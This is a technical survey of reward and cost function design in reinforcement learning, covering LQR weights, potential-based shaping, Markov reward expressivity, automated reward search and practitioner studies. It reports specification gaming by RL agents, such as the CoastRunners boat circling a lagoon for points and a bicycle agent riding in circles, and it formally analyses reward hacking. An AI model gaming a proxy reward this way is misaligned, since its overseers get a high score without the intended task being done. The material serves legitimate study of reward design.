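# Reward and Cost Function Design in Reinforcement Learning, and the Automated Search for Reward Functions

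## Reward functions, cost functions and the search for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, observes the result and receives a number, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the highest total. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and usually a person has to write it. Engineers who design controllers for motors or aircraft write much the same thing with the sign reversed and call it a cost function. If training goes well, the program learns whatever behaviour earns the most reward, so the person writing the rule has to find numbers that lead to the intended behaviour, which is harder than it sounds. Since about 2009, researchers have tried to automate part of this work with search procedures that propose reward functions, train a program under each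 one and keep those that work.

### States, actions, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The learner picks an *action*, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that move from s to s′. The learner chooses actions using a *policy*, which gives a probability to each available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy but not the environment or the reward function.

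The learner maximises the *return*, which is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37% of its value, while with γ = 0.5, a reward only ten steps away counts for about a thousandth. Changing γ can therefore change which behaviour is worth learning.

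The learner maximises the sum of its rewards over time, so a designer who considers only how good each situation is in isolation can set rewards badly. A reward of 0.1 collected on each of 200 steps adds up to 20 before discounting, which is more than a single reward of 10.

According to *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021), the return in reinforcement learning is the negative of the cost in motion planning and control theory, and is close to what researchers in evolutionary computation call fitness. Because return and cost differ only in sign, lessons about badly chosen costs also apply to rewards.

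### How two weights decide behaviour

A controller with a single dimension shows how much the numbers matter. Let x be the distance of some object from its target and u the push that the controller applies at each step, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).

The designer wants to keep x small and avoid violent pushes, which burn fuel and wear out the motor. A standard way to express both goals is to give each step a cost of q·x² + r·u² and minimise the sum over all future steps. This is the simplest case of the linear quadratic regulator. *LQR Control* (Murray, 2006) gives the general form, in which matrices Q and R replace the two weights.

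The best policy is to push back in proportion to the distance, u = −K·x. The gain is K = P/(r + P), where P is the positive root of P² = q(P + r). With q = r = 1, the gain is about 0.62, so each push removes about 62% of the remaining distance. Raising r to 10 lowers the gain to about 0.27. The table shows both controllers starting from x = 10.

| Weight on effort (r) | Gain K | Steps until x is below 1 | Total of x² | Total of u² |
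|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 3 | 117 | 45 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 8 | 214 | 16 |

The first controller is quick and rough, and the second is slow and gentle. With r = 1, the quick controller has a cost of 162 and the gentle one 230, so the quick one is better. With r = 10, their costs are 564 and 370, so the gentle one is better. Each controller is optimal under the cost function that produced it, so neither function can be used to decide which controller is better overall.

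No equation gives the right r, because r is an input to the calculation. Chen writes in *Linear Quadratic Optimal Control* that the designer defines the performance index ahead of time. The designer also chooses which signals to keep small, and Hespanha, in a textbook treatment of the same regulator, tells readers to regard these signals as design parameters. As a simple starting point, he mentions Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one over the square of the largest value the designer will accept. If the largest acceptable distance is 1 and the largest acceptable push is about 0.32, the rule gives q = 1 and r = 10. This is useful, but the designer still has to decide what is acceptable from knowledge of the fuel bill, the motor or the passenger. The designer then adjusts the weights by eye. A reply in the MathWorks user-forum thread *How to tune the matrices Q and R in LQR controller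 design*, which is only anecdotal evidence, describes an iterative process of looking at the response, changing the weights and looking again.

Even this is the easy case, because the designer can solve for the best policy with a line of algebra and immediately see what a new weight does. Reinforcement learning generally has no such formula, so the designer has to train a policy under a reward to find out what it does.

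### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and a boat

The most direct reward measures only success, for example 1 if the robot has picked up the cube and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is *sparse*. It matches what the designer wants, but a learner that starts with random movements may never pick up the cube, and then every attempt gets 0 and the learner has nothing to learn from. A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at most steps, for example a little for moving the gripper towards the cube, more for touching it and still more for lifting it. Adding such rewards to the success reward to guide learning is called *reward shaping*.

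The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, advises that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, quotes this advice and points out that Sutton and Barto break it in the same book, where one of their agents receives a bonus for exploring. Designers are tempted to break it because a reward for the outcome alone can be hard to learn from. In driving, an example from Knox and colleagues, much of a trip's value arrives at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that produced it, and a learner with only that final signal has great trouble working out which decisions helped.

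The learner may find a way to collect the guiding rewards without doing the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known case from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course but earn nothing directly for progress around it. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the score found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets repeatedly as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

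The mistake can be described in two ways. DeepMind (2020) treated the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. In OpenAI's slightly different account, the team had included the game in an internal benchmark on the assumption that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so the points served as both the performance measure and the training signal. The difference matters greatly for automated reward design. A search that evaluated policies by finishing time would reject the reward that led to the lagoon, whereas one that evaluated them by points would count it a success.

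### The search for a reward

A designer working by hand proposes a reward, trains a policy, watches what it does, guesses which part of the reward caused any bad behaviour, then revises the reward and repeats the process. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares automated versions of this loop, mentions the joking name "graduate student descent" for it. Most practitioners work this way, but Knox and colleagues found no formal account of how practitioners compare one reward with another. Anecdotal evidence led Knox and colleagues to describe a mixture of subjective judgements of the trained policies and reflection on what in the reward might have caused the problems.

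To automate the loop one has to say exactly what it is looking for. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated two things that people often run together: the reward from which the agent learns, and the fitness by which the designer judges the result. In the notation of *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the problem is to find

R* ∈ argmax E[ F( A_M(R) ) ], with R ranging over a set 𝓡 of candidate rewards.

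In this formula, R is one candidate reward function. A_M is a learning procedure that trains in environment M, so A_M(R) is the policy that training under R produces. F is the *task metric*, a score for that policy, such as the fraction of attempts in which the robot lifts the cube. E averages the score over chance, since training twice under the same reward can produce different policies. The argmax selects the candidates with the highest average.

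Because the formula includes the learner A, R* is the best reward for a particular learner in a particular environment. A different algorithm, or the same one with a different discount factor, may need a different reward. The set 𝓡 of candidate rewards limits the search. If the candidates are weighted sums of five terms that a person chose, the search can only tune the weights.

There are two optimisations here, one inside the other. The *inner loop* is ordinary reinforcement learning, which holds R fixed and improves the policy. The *outer loop* changes R according to how well the resulting policy scores on F. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article on the same framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, describes "two (nested) searches". *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, likewise describes a search for good policies within a search for good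 reward.

The search takes a lot of computation because each trial in the outer loop requires a complete training run in the inner loop. Reading the reward is a poor way to predict the result of that run. In one example in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a language model wrote eight rewards for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight passed the checks on the code. After a million training steps with each reward, the best policy succeeded in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

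A bad reward function can do well in a single training run by chance, so a careful experimenter trains several policies under each candidate, which adds to the computation. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on a toy problem, with ten runs each, using Q-learning, an algorithm simple enough to make this practical. For algorithms based on neural networks, whose runs took between 3 and 11 minutes each, they cut the list to 107. Ten runs for each of the 5,196 reward functions with just one of these algorithms would have taken between 108 and 397 days, one run at a time.

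Searching for rewards takes more computing time with simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* ran 93 searches on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, using about 2,200 hours of high-end GPU time. Each search trained 40 policies, which works out to roughly 24 GPU-hours per search, or 35 minutes per reward tried. Much of the research on reward search aims to get more out of each training run or to skip runs that look hopeless.

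The formula also requires an explicit F, which the manual loop does not. A designer who watches videos of a robot can recognize a bad gait without writing F down, but an automated outer loop needs a program, or some other kind of judge, to evaluate every policy. Automation therefore takes over proposing and revising R, but somebody has to supply F. How much this helps depends on whether F is easier to write than R was. It plainly can be for lifting a cube, but that is far from obvious for driving well.

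### The Hungry-Thirsty gridworld

Much of the careful work on these questions uses a toy problem from Singh and colleagues' 2009 paper. An agent lives on a six-by-six grid, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. Food is in one corner and water in another. Their locations vary between environments but stay fixed for the agent's lifetime. On each step the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink.

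Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent is not thirsty. It removes hunger for just one step. Drinking works only at the water and removes thirst, which returns with probability 0.1 on each later step. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase this number, but an agent that never drinks will soon be unable to eat. The best behaviour is to drink, walk to the food, eat on every step until thirst returns, and go back to the water.

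The reward can depend only on hunger and thirst, which leaves four cases, so a whole reward function is four numbers, in the order [a, b, c, d]:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Not hungry** | c | d |

The reward that copies the metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], is sparse and can be slow to learn from. In the worst layout of the six-by-six grid, food and water are 16 steps apart. An agent that drinks and then walks straight to the food has a chance of roughly 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of arriving before thirst returns, and an untrained agent's chance is lower because it wanders. A designer may therefore want to raise b relative to a, so that quenching thirst brings some reward. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found does this. But if b is at least as large as both c and d, the agent can do no better than to stay at the water and keep drinking.

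Papers use different versions of the task, so their scores are not directly comparable. Singh and colleagues gave the agent one continuous life of 75,000 steps and searched 3,240 reward functions. Booth and colleagues split the experience into episodes of 200 steps and also used a smaller, four-by-four grid, where food and water are at most 9 steps apart.

The problem is small enough for a computer to work out a near-optimal policy for any four reward values, so researchers can check whether a reward encodes the task separately from whether a learner can use it successfully. Everyone can also agree on the metric, which is often not true of real tasks. Booth and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, because specifying the true metric is hard in many circumstances, and their method would not readily apply there.

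## What has been proved about designing a reward

Proving before training that a reward leads to the right behaviour would save much of the computation described above. Researchers have proved only a few general results of this kind, mostly for environments with finitely many states and learners that find the best policy. They cover when a bonus is harmless, which tasks a reward can express, and when it is safe to optimise a substitute for the true goal. Real learners often fall short of the best policy, so the useful evidence about them is mostly experimental.

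### Bonuses that cancel out

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The program rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres' radius around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal and losing none on the rest.

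Klassen's lecture slides on the theory of shaping, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last. Every step has a reward of -1, except the step into the goal, which has a reward of 100. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step between positions, to guide the learner. The table shows the effect on a learner that starts farthest from the goal, without discounting. Its last row uses a different kind of bonus, explained below.

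| Reward | Step forward | Step back | One step forward and one back | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| 3 for each forward step | +2 | −1 | +1 | 106 |
| Bonus from a potential | +2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

With the naive bonus, going forward and back earns 1 each time. A learner that does this 107 times collects more than it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can continue indefinitely. Whether the bonus does harm depends on the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the bonus is harmless. With γ = 0.999, the figures are about 501 and 106, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

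Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a form of bonus that avoids the problem under any discount factor below 1. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the bicycle example, the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal's potential is also 9. With γ = 1, a forward step between positions adds 3 to the reward and a backward step subtracts 3, so the loop's total reward is −2, the same as without the bonus.

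The same cancellation happens on every path. Over a run through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). No policy can change the state it starts from, so the bonuses shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change the ranking of policies. Klassen's slides give the proof one action at a time. In state s, the value of every action a falls by Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The reduction is the same under any policy, so nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

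Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form changes the optimal policy for some environment and some original reward. A naive bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as it was above with γ = 0.99, but the designer has to know the environment to be sure. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extended the theorem from added bonuses to the full set of transformations that preserve the optimal policies.

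A small mistake can easily break the guarantee. If a designer forgets the γ in the formula and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) with a discounting learner, each loop from a low state to a high one and back earns a small positive reward. In the bicycle example with γ = 0.99, this is 0.03 per loop. Stopping runs after a fixed time or a failure can also break the guarantee, because the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then depends on where the run ended. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this term. For undiscounted problems, Klassen adds the condition that every policy eventually reaches a final state. The bicycle example breaks this condition, since the rider can shuttle forever, but using a γ just below 1 fixes the problem.

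The theorem does not specify which potential to choose. The ideal would be Φ(s) = V*(s), the return that the best policy earns from s. The best action in every state would then have a shaped value of zero and every other action a negative value, so the learner would hardly need to look ahead. But a designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so Ng, Harada and Russell estimated it in their grid-world experiments. They used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, because each move went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They also tried half that amount. A bad estimate can slow learning, but it does not change the best policy.

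Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns, one for each action in each state, and corrects an entry after every step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner receiving a potential-based bonus makes the same corrections as a learner that receives no bonus but starts with the potentials already in its table, where they act as a first guess about which states are good. The two also behave identically under a broad class of rules for choosing actions.

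Most shaping in practice does not have this form. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a survey of 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, 13 of which used shaping. Knox and his colleagues fully characterised eight of those 13, and none used a recognised safe method or discussed whether its shaping was safe.

One reason is that designers naturally reward a state, such as being near the centre of the lane. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this direct shaping, which gives the learner the current value of Φ at each step, with potential-based shaping, which rewards an improvement in Φ. A car that stays in the centre for 1,000 steps collects the direct bonus 1,000 times. Under potential-based shaping, it receives γΦ − Φ at each step, which is a small loss when Φ is positive. This can look wrong to a designer who meant to encourage staying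 in the centre.

Many shaping terms also serve two purposes. A reward for keeping a distance from other cars may help a learner discover how to drive, but passengers probably want that distance too. A potential-based bonus cancels out, so it cannot express a lasting preference, and a designer who converted the whole term into one would lose the part that reflects what passengers want. Knox recommends writing an unshaped reward first and adding the shaping separately, but observes that most problems come with a single reward that already mixes the two. Even a designer who separates them may not get the guarantee. Knox warns that people often overlook its assumptions, including that the learner stores its values in a table.

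Knox also considers shaping safe when a procedure with an unshaped reward or fitness function controls the learner that receives the shaped reward. Reward search has this structure because its outer loop evaluates every policy by the task metric. The protection then comes from testing, so it depends on how well the metric captures the task.

### Tasks that no reward can express

The shaping theorem assumes a reward that already captures the task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether such a reward always exists. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel and colleagues considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. In each case, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

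A small example shows why. Suppose a machine alternates between a left room and a right room, whatever it does, and can press button A or button B in each room. The designer wants it to use different buttons in the two rooms, so the policies AB (A on the left, B on the right) and BA are acceptable, and AA and BB are not. This is a version of an example that Abel and colleagues compare to XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

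Because the buttons do not affect where the machine goes, its return is simply a contribution from the left room plus a contribution from the right. Writing V for the return of a policy, it follows that

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB),

since each side contains the contribution of each button in each room exactly once. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards makes AB and BA the two best policies. Abel and colleagues give a more familiar case as well. On a grid where the state is just the agent's position, no Markov reward makes the four policies "always go north", "always go south" and so on better than all the others.

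Both cases lack memory. If the state included the last button pressed, a reward of 1 for pressing a different one would work. A designer who cannot produce a behaviour with any reward may therefore need to change what the learner observes. Researchers have also developed languages that describe tasks over time, including temporal logic and reward machines, which track how far a task has progressed.

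Some of the inexpressible tasks are less worrying. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, the designer accepts one policy and rejects another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can separate the two, but the agent behaves the same under both.

Abel and colleagues provide a test for finite environments with known dynamics. When the designer supplies a set of acceptable policies, the test finds a suitable reward or proves that none exists.

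1. List every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one action and is not itself acceptable.
2. For each policy on either list, calculate how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return, and every other listed policy to have a return lower by at least some margin ε.
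4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, those rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

Step 4 is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly. The whole test runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This speed depends on allowing rewards to take any numerical value. If they can take only finitely many values, a variant of the problem is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known.

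The main obstacle to using the test in practice is that it requires a complete model of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. A designer who could write that list for a walking robot would not need reinforcement learning to make it walk. A designer may also need a single reward that works in several environments. The method can be used to search for one, but Abel and colleagues proved that a task may be expressible in each environment separately even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

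To measure how common this problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at each of many settings, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these figures don't apply to them. In a separate experiment on a small grid with a fire and a goal, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy under a reward that the test had produced. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward made different policies optimal. The test's reward had a large advantage in this comparison because it was computed from the acceptable policies.

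The impossibility result also matters less to someone who needs only one good policy. In the two-room example, a reward of 1 for A on the left and 1 for B on the right leads the machine to choose AB, which is acceptable. The reward misrepresents the task because it ranks BA last, although BA is also acceptable. A search that scored each finished policy by whether the buttons differed would still accept this reward. The search's metric can depend on the whole history of a run even when the reward cannot.

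### When a substitute reward is safe

Most designers train on a proxy that is simpler than what they care about, and hope that more of one brings more of the other. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) formalizes this hope by calling a proxy *unhackable* with respect to the true reward if raising the expected return under the proxy can never lower the expected return under the true reward. In other words, the two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, although one may treat as equal two policies that the other distinguishes.

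Unhackability is a very strong condition. If we allow all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for any set of policies that contains an open set, which is roughly a policy and every small variation on it.

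The reason is that expected return is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. If policies are points on a map with these visit counts as coordinates, the expected return under a given reward is like height on a uniform slope. Unless two slopes rise in the same direction, some direction on the map leads uphill on one and downhill on the other.

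Skalse and colleagues point out that leaving terms out of a reward function is usually unsafe, even though intuition suggests otherwise. For example, a designer might value a cleaning robot's time in the kitchen and the hall equally, but use a proxy that counts only the kitchen. If the robot goes from spending 0.3 of its time in the kitchen and 0.5 in the hall to spending 0.4 and 0.1, the proxy rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while the true value falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

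The proxy can be unhackable if the set of policies is restricted. Suppose the robot can only stay idle, spend half its time on the kitchen, or spend half on each room. The true values are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the proxy values are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The proxy gives the last two policies the same value but never reverses the true order, so it is unhackable on this set. Adding one policy with x = 0.6 and y = 0 makes it hackable, because the proxy ranks that policy above cleaning both rooms, which has a higher true value.

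Skalse and colleagues proved that useful proxies of this sort always exist for finite sets of policies, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects their theorem. Provided the visit counts of the policies do not all lie on one line, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not treat them all as equal. On the map, one can find such a proxy by tilting the slope gradually until two points first become level. The proxy then treats those two policies as equal, but it does not reverse the order of any pair. The result covers deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, because a finite environment has only finitely many of them.

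The theorem is of limited use to a designer. It shows that some safe proxy exists, but not that the designer's chosen proxy is safe, and checking that would require knowing every policy that training might produce. A neural network that outputs action probabilities and has continuously adjustable weights is also much closer to the setting of the negative result than to a short list of policies.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is "clearly too restrictive", since it rules out every proxy except the true reward up to scaling. The paper argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal, and should not count every shortfall from the optimum as hacking. The objection seems right if the aim is to predict what will go wrong in practice, because a pair of rewards counts as hackable if they rank any two policies in opposite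 orders, even if no learner would ever move from one policy to the other. The theorem does show, however, that a simplified reward is not guaranteed to be safe for every policy just because it leaves things out and adds nothing wrong.

The theorem also applies to the task metric in a reward search if both the metric and the designer's actual aim can be written as sums of per-step rewards. The metric is then a proxy for the aim, and over the set of all stochastic policies it is hackable unless the two rank the policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal.

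### Why a limited learner can need a different reward

Singh and colleagues showed in 2009 that training on the designer's exact goal can be a poor choice, even though almost every change to a reward risks changing the best policy. Their *optimal reward problem* is the search problem set out earlier, with the score averaged over a range of environments, and it does not require the reward to resemble the metric.

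In the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, they solved it by brute force, testing all 3,240 candidate rewards with values between −1 and 1. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.99, and for each reward the researchers tried a coarse range of learning and exploration rates and kept the best average result. The best reward gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 when fed but thirsty, and 0.5 when fed and not thirsty.

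This reward encourages drinking, since a hungry agent's reward rises from −0.05 to −0.01 per step when it quenches its thirst. Many rewards beat those based only on being fed, and every reward that beat the best fed-only reward penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that value did better than no penalty. With some other rewards, agents were free of thirst far more of the time but ate too rarely. The values for a fed agent are probably less informative, because agents were so rarely fed that Singh and colleagues left those cases out of their analysis of the penalty.

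The winning reward is hackable by the standard of the previous theorem, because it ranks some bad policies in the wrong order. Over 50 steps, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking never eats, so it scores 0 on the metric, but it collects an undiscounted return of about −0.7. An agent that is thirsty on 40 of the steps and eats once scores 1 but collects about −1.6. Yet this reward led to better results on the metric than any other candidate. The search compared only the lifetimes that agents actually lived, so misranking policies that a learner does not settle on did not count against a reward.

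A reward that copied the metric, positive when the agent was fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that it led to too little exploration. When rewards are negative, actions the agent has tried look worse than actions it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward that is never negative doesn't have this effect. Q-learning eventually converges on the best policy for whatever reward it receives, but the agents lived for only 75,000 steps, and the searched reward did better because of what they could learn in that time.

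A second experiment used two boxes containing food that escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000-step lifetime, so nothing the agent did in the first half could directly improve its score. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave a smaller penalty for opening a box (−0.01) than for ordinary hunger (−0.05). Agents trained with it learned to open boxes before any food appeared, so they could already do it when the food arrived.

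Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked why giving an agent a reward other than the designer's own goal can help. If the candidate rewards include that goal, then by definition the best candidate cannot do worse than it. They conjectured that the best candidate often does strictly better for a limited agent and that an unlimited agent gains nothing, but they supported this with five experiments, not a proof.

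In the clearest experiment, an agent searched for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors. Each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent planned by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, and the next worm could be up to eight steps away. When the worm was beyond its planning range, a reward for eating gave the agent no reason to prefer one direction to another. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions the agent had not taken recently in its current position, and searched for the best weights on eating and this bonus.

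With a planning depth of zero, the agent acted at random under any reward, so the bonus made no difference. At a depth of eight or more, the reward for eating alone was already optimal. At depths in between, the searched reward helped greatly, and in some cases the agent did at least as well as one that planned two steps further ahead with only the reward for eating.

Other agents had poor senses or an inaccurate model of their world. The table gives the average number of worms eaten per step. The last column shows the agent that Sorg and colleagues used as the standard of good performance in each case.

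| Agent's limitation | Random behaviour | Rewarded for eating only | Best searched reward | Standard for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the worm only in its own square | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Cannot tell two squares of a dark room apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Models a strong wind incorrectly | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The agent in the first row did about 700 times worse than chance when its reward exactly matched the designer's goal. In the dark room, the agent rewarded only for eating kept leaving by the side it had entered, because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The reward found by search included a penalty for places where the model's predictions were wrong, and the agent learned to walk around the room.

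These results do not conflict with the shaping theorem, which concerns the best policy for the full return. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead does not maximise the full return. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) acts as an estimate of the value of the last state it considers, so even a potential-based bonus can change its behaviour, and a good one can help a lot. But an agent that cannot detect the worm from a distance has to keep searching for ever. Sorg and colleagues point out that work on shaping aims at faster convergence to a final behaviour, whereas in their foraging tasks it was best to keep exploring and never converge.

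The gain also depends on which limitation the agent has, so a searched reward is partly specific to the learner it was found for. It can still work in another environment. The reward found for the dark room worked nearly as well in the wind, with 0.0782 worms per step, and the reward found for the wind did as well in the dark room as the one found there. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 made almost no difference in either environment. However, both environments hindered the same kind of agent in much the same way, by making its model wrong in one spot. In a fifth experiment, on the standard problem of swinging up a two-part pendulum, a reward for height helped at every resolution of the learner's value table except the coarsest.

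Search did only part of the design work here. Sorg and colleagues had to identify the learner's limitations themselves and choose features that they expected to compensate for each one, such as how recently the agent had taken an action. The search then set two or three weights. The researchers write that they had sharp intuitions only about the signs of the weights, not their precise values.

In Hungry-Thirsty, running a single lifetime under each of the 3,240 rewards takes 243 million steps, before any repetition or variation in the learning settings. Bratman and colleagues call such results "weak mitigation" of a learner's limits, because they show only that a better reward exists. Finding one must also take less computation than improving the learner directly, and much of the later work on using gradients to find a good reward grew out of that requirement.

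## What surveys, audits and observed design sessions show about the effort

Sorg and colleagues could guess the signs of good reward weights but left the exact values to a search. Most practitioners choose the values themselves. Researchers have studied how well they do this by surveying them, recalculating the rewards in their published papers and watching people design a reward for the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld.

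### What practitioners report

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward function in the past year. The respondents worked in the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies or at two US research universities. Half had designed their most recent reward for a robotics task, and 22 of the 24 (92%) had used trial and error to design theirs.

Respondents could give several answers to each question. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, and ten had started by specifying a performance objective. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent and 15 plotted a performance metric. Six plotted the return under the reward they were changing, a poor guide because each change to the reward also changes the scale of the return. In this small group, more respondents had revised a reward because learning had levelled off at an unsatisfactory standard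 (13) than because the agent had found a loophole (seven).

Knox and colleagues got a similar answer from autonomous driving researchers. For eight of the 19 papers in the audit, the researchers described how they had designed their rewards. In all eight cases, they had written a weighted sum of terms and adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Booth and colleagues cite this as a finding about every paper in the audit, but Knox and colleagues only suspected it of the other 11.

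### Reward overfitting

People who design rewards by trial and error usually test them with one algorithm and a few settings. A reward chosen this way may work with that algorithm and fail with others. Booth and colleagues call this *reward overfitting*, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely.

Their definition uses the idea of a *learning context*, which consists of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. Let M be the task metric, D₁ the contexts in which the designer tested the reward, and D a wider range of contexts. A reward r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward r₂ such that

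E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D].

In other words, r₁ outperforms r₂ where the designer tested it but does worse across the wider range. Whether a reward counts as overfit therefore depends on the choice of D. The exploration bonus that helped Sorg and colleagues' short-sighted foragers would probably count as overfit if D consisted mostly of agents that plan far ahead.

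Tuning the reward for one algorithm need not worry someone who only wants one agent to work, but it matters more to researchers who compare algorithms, since one may win only because somebody tuned the reward for it. It can also mislead a researcher who removes a component from an algorithm to see whether the component helps, since performance may fall only because the designer tuned the reward with that component in place.

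To find out how common overfitting is, Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents under each of the 5,196 Hungry-Thirsty rewards, in runs of 2,000 episodes with different discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward by how many steps the agent spent not hungry during training, so fast learning counted as well as the final policy. To compare algorithms, they used 107 hand-written rewards and added three algorithms based on neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN).

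They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of rewards in the same order, −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders, and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Learners compared | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Q-learning with γ = 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
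| Q-learning with learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

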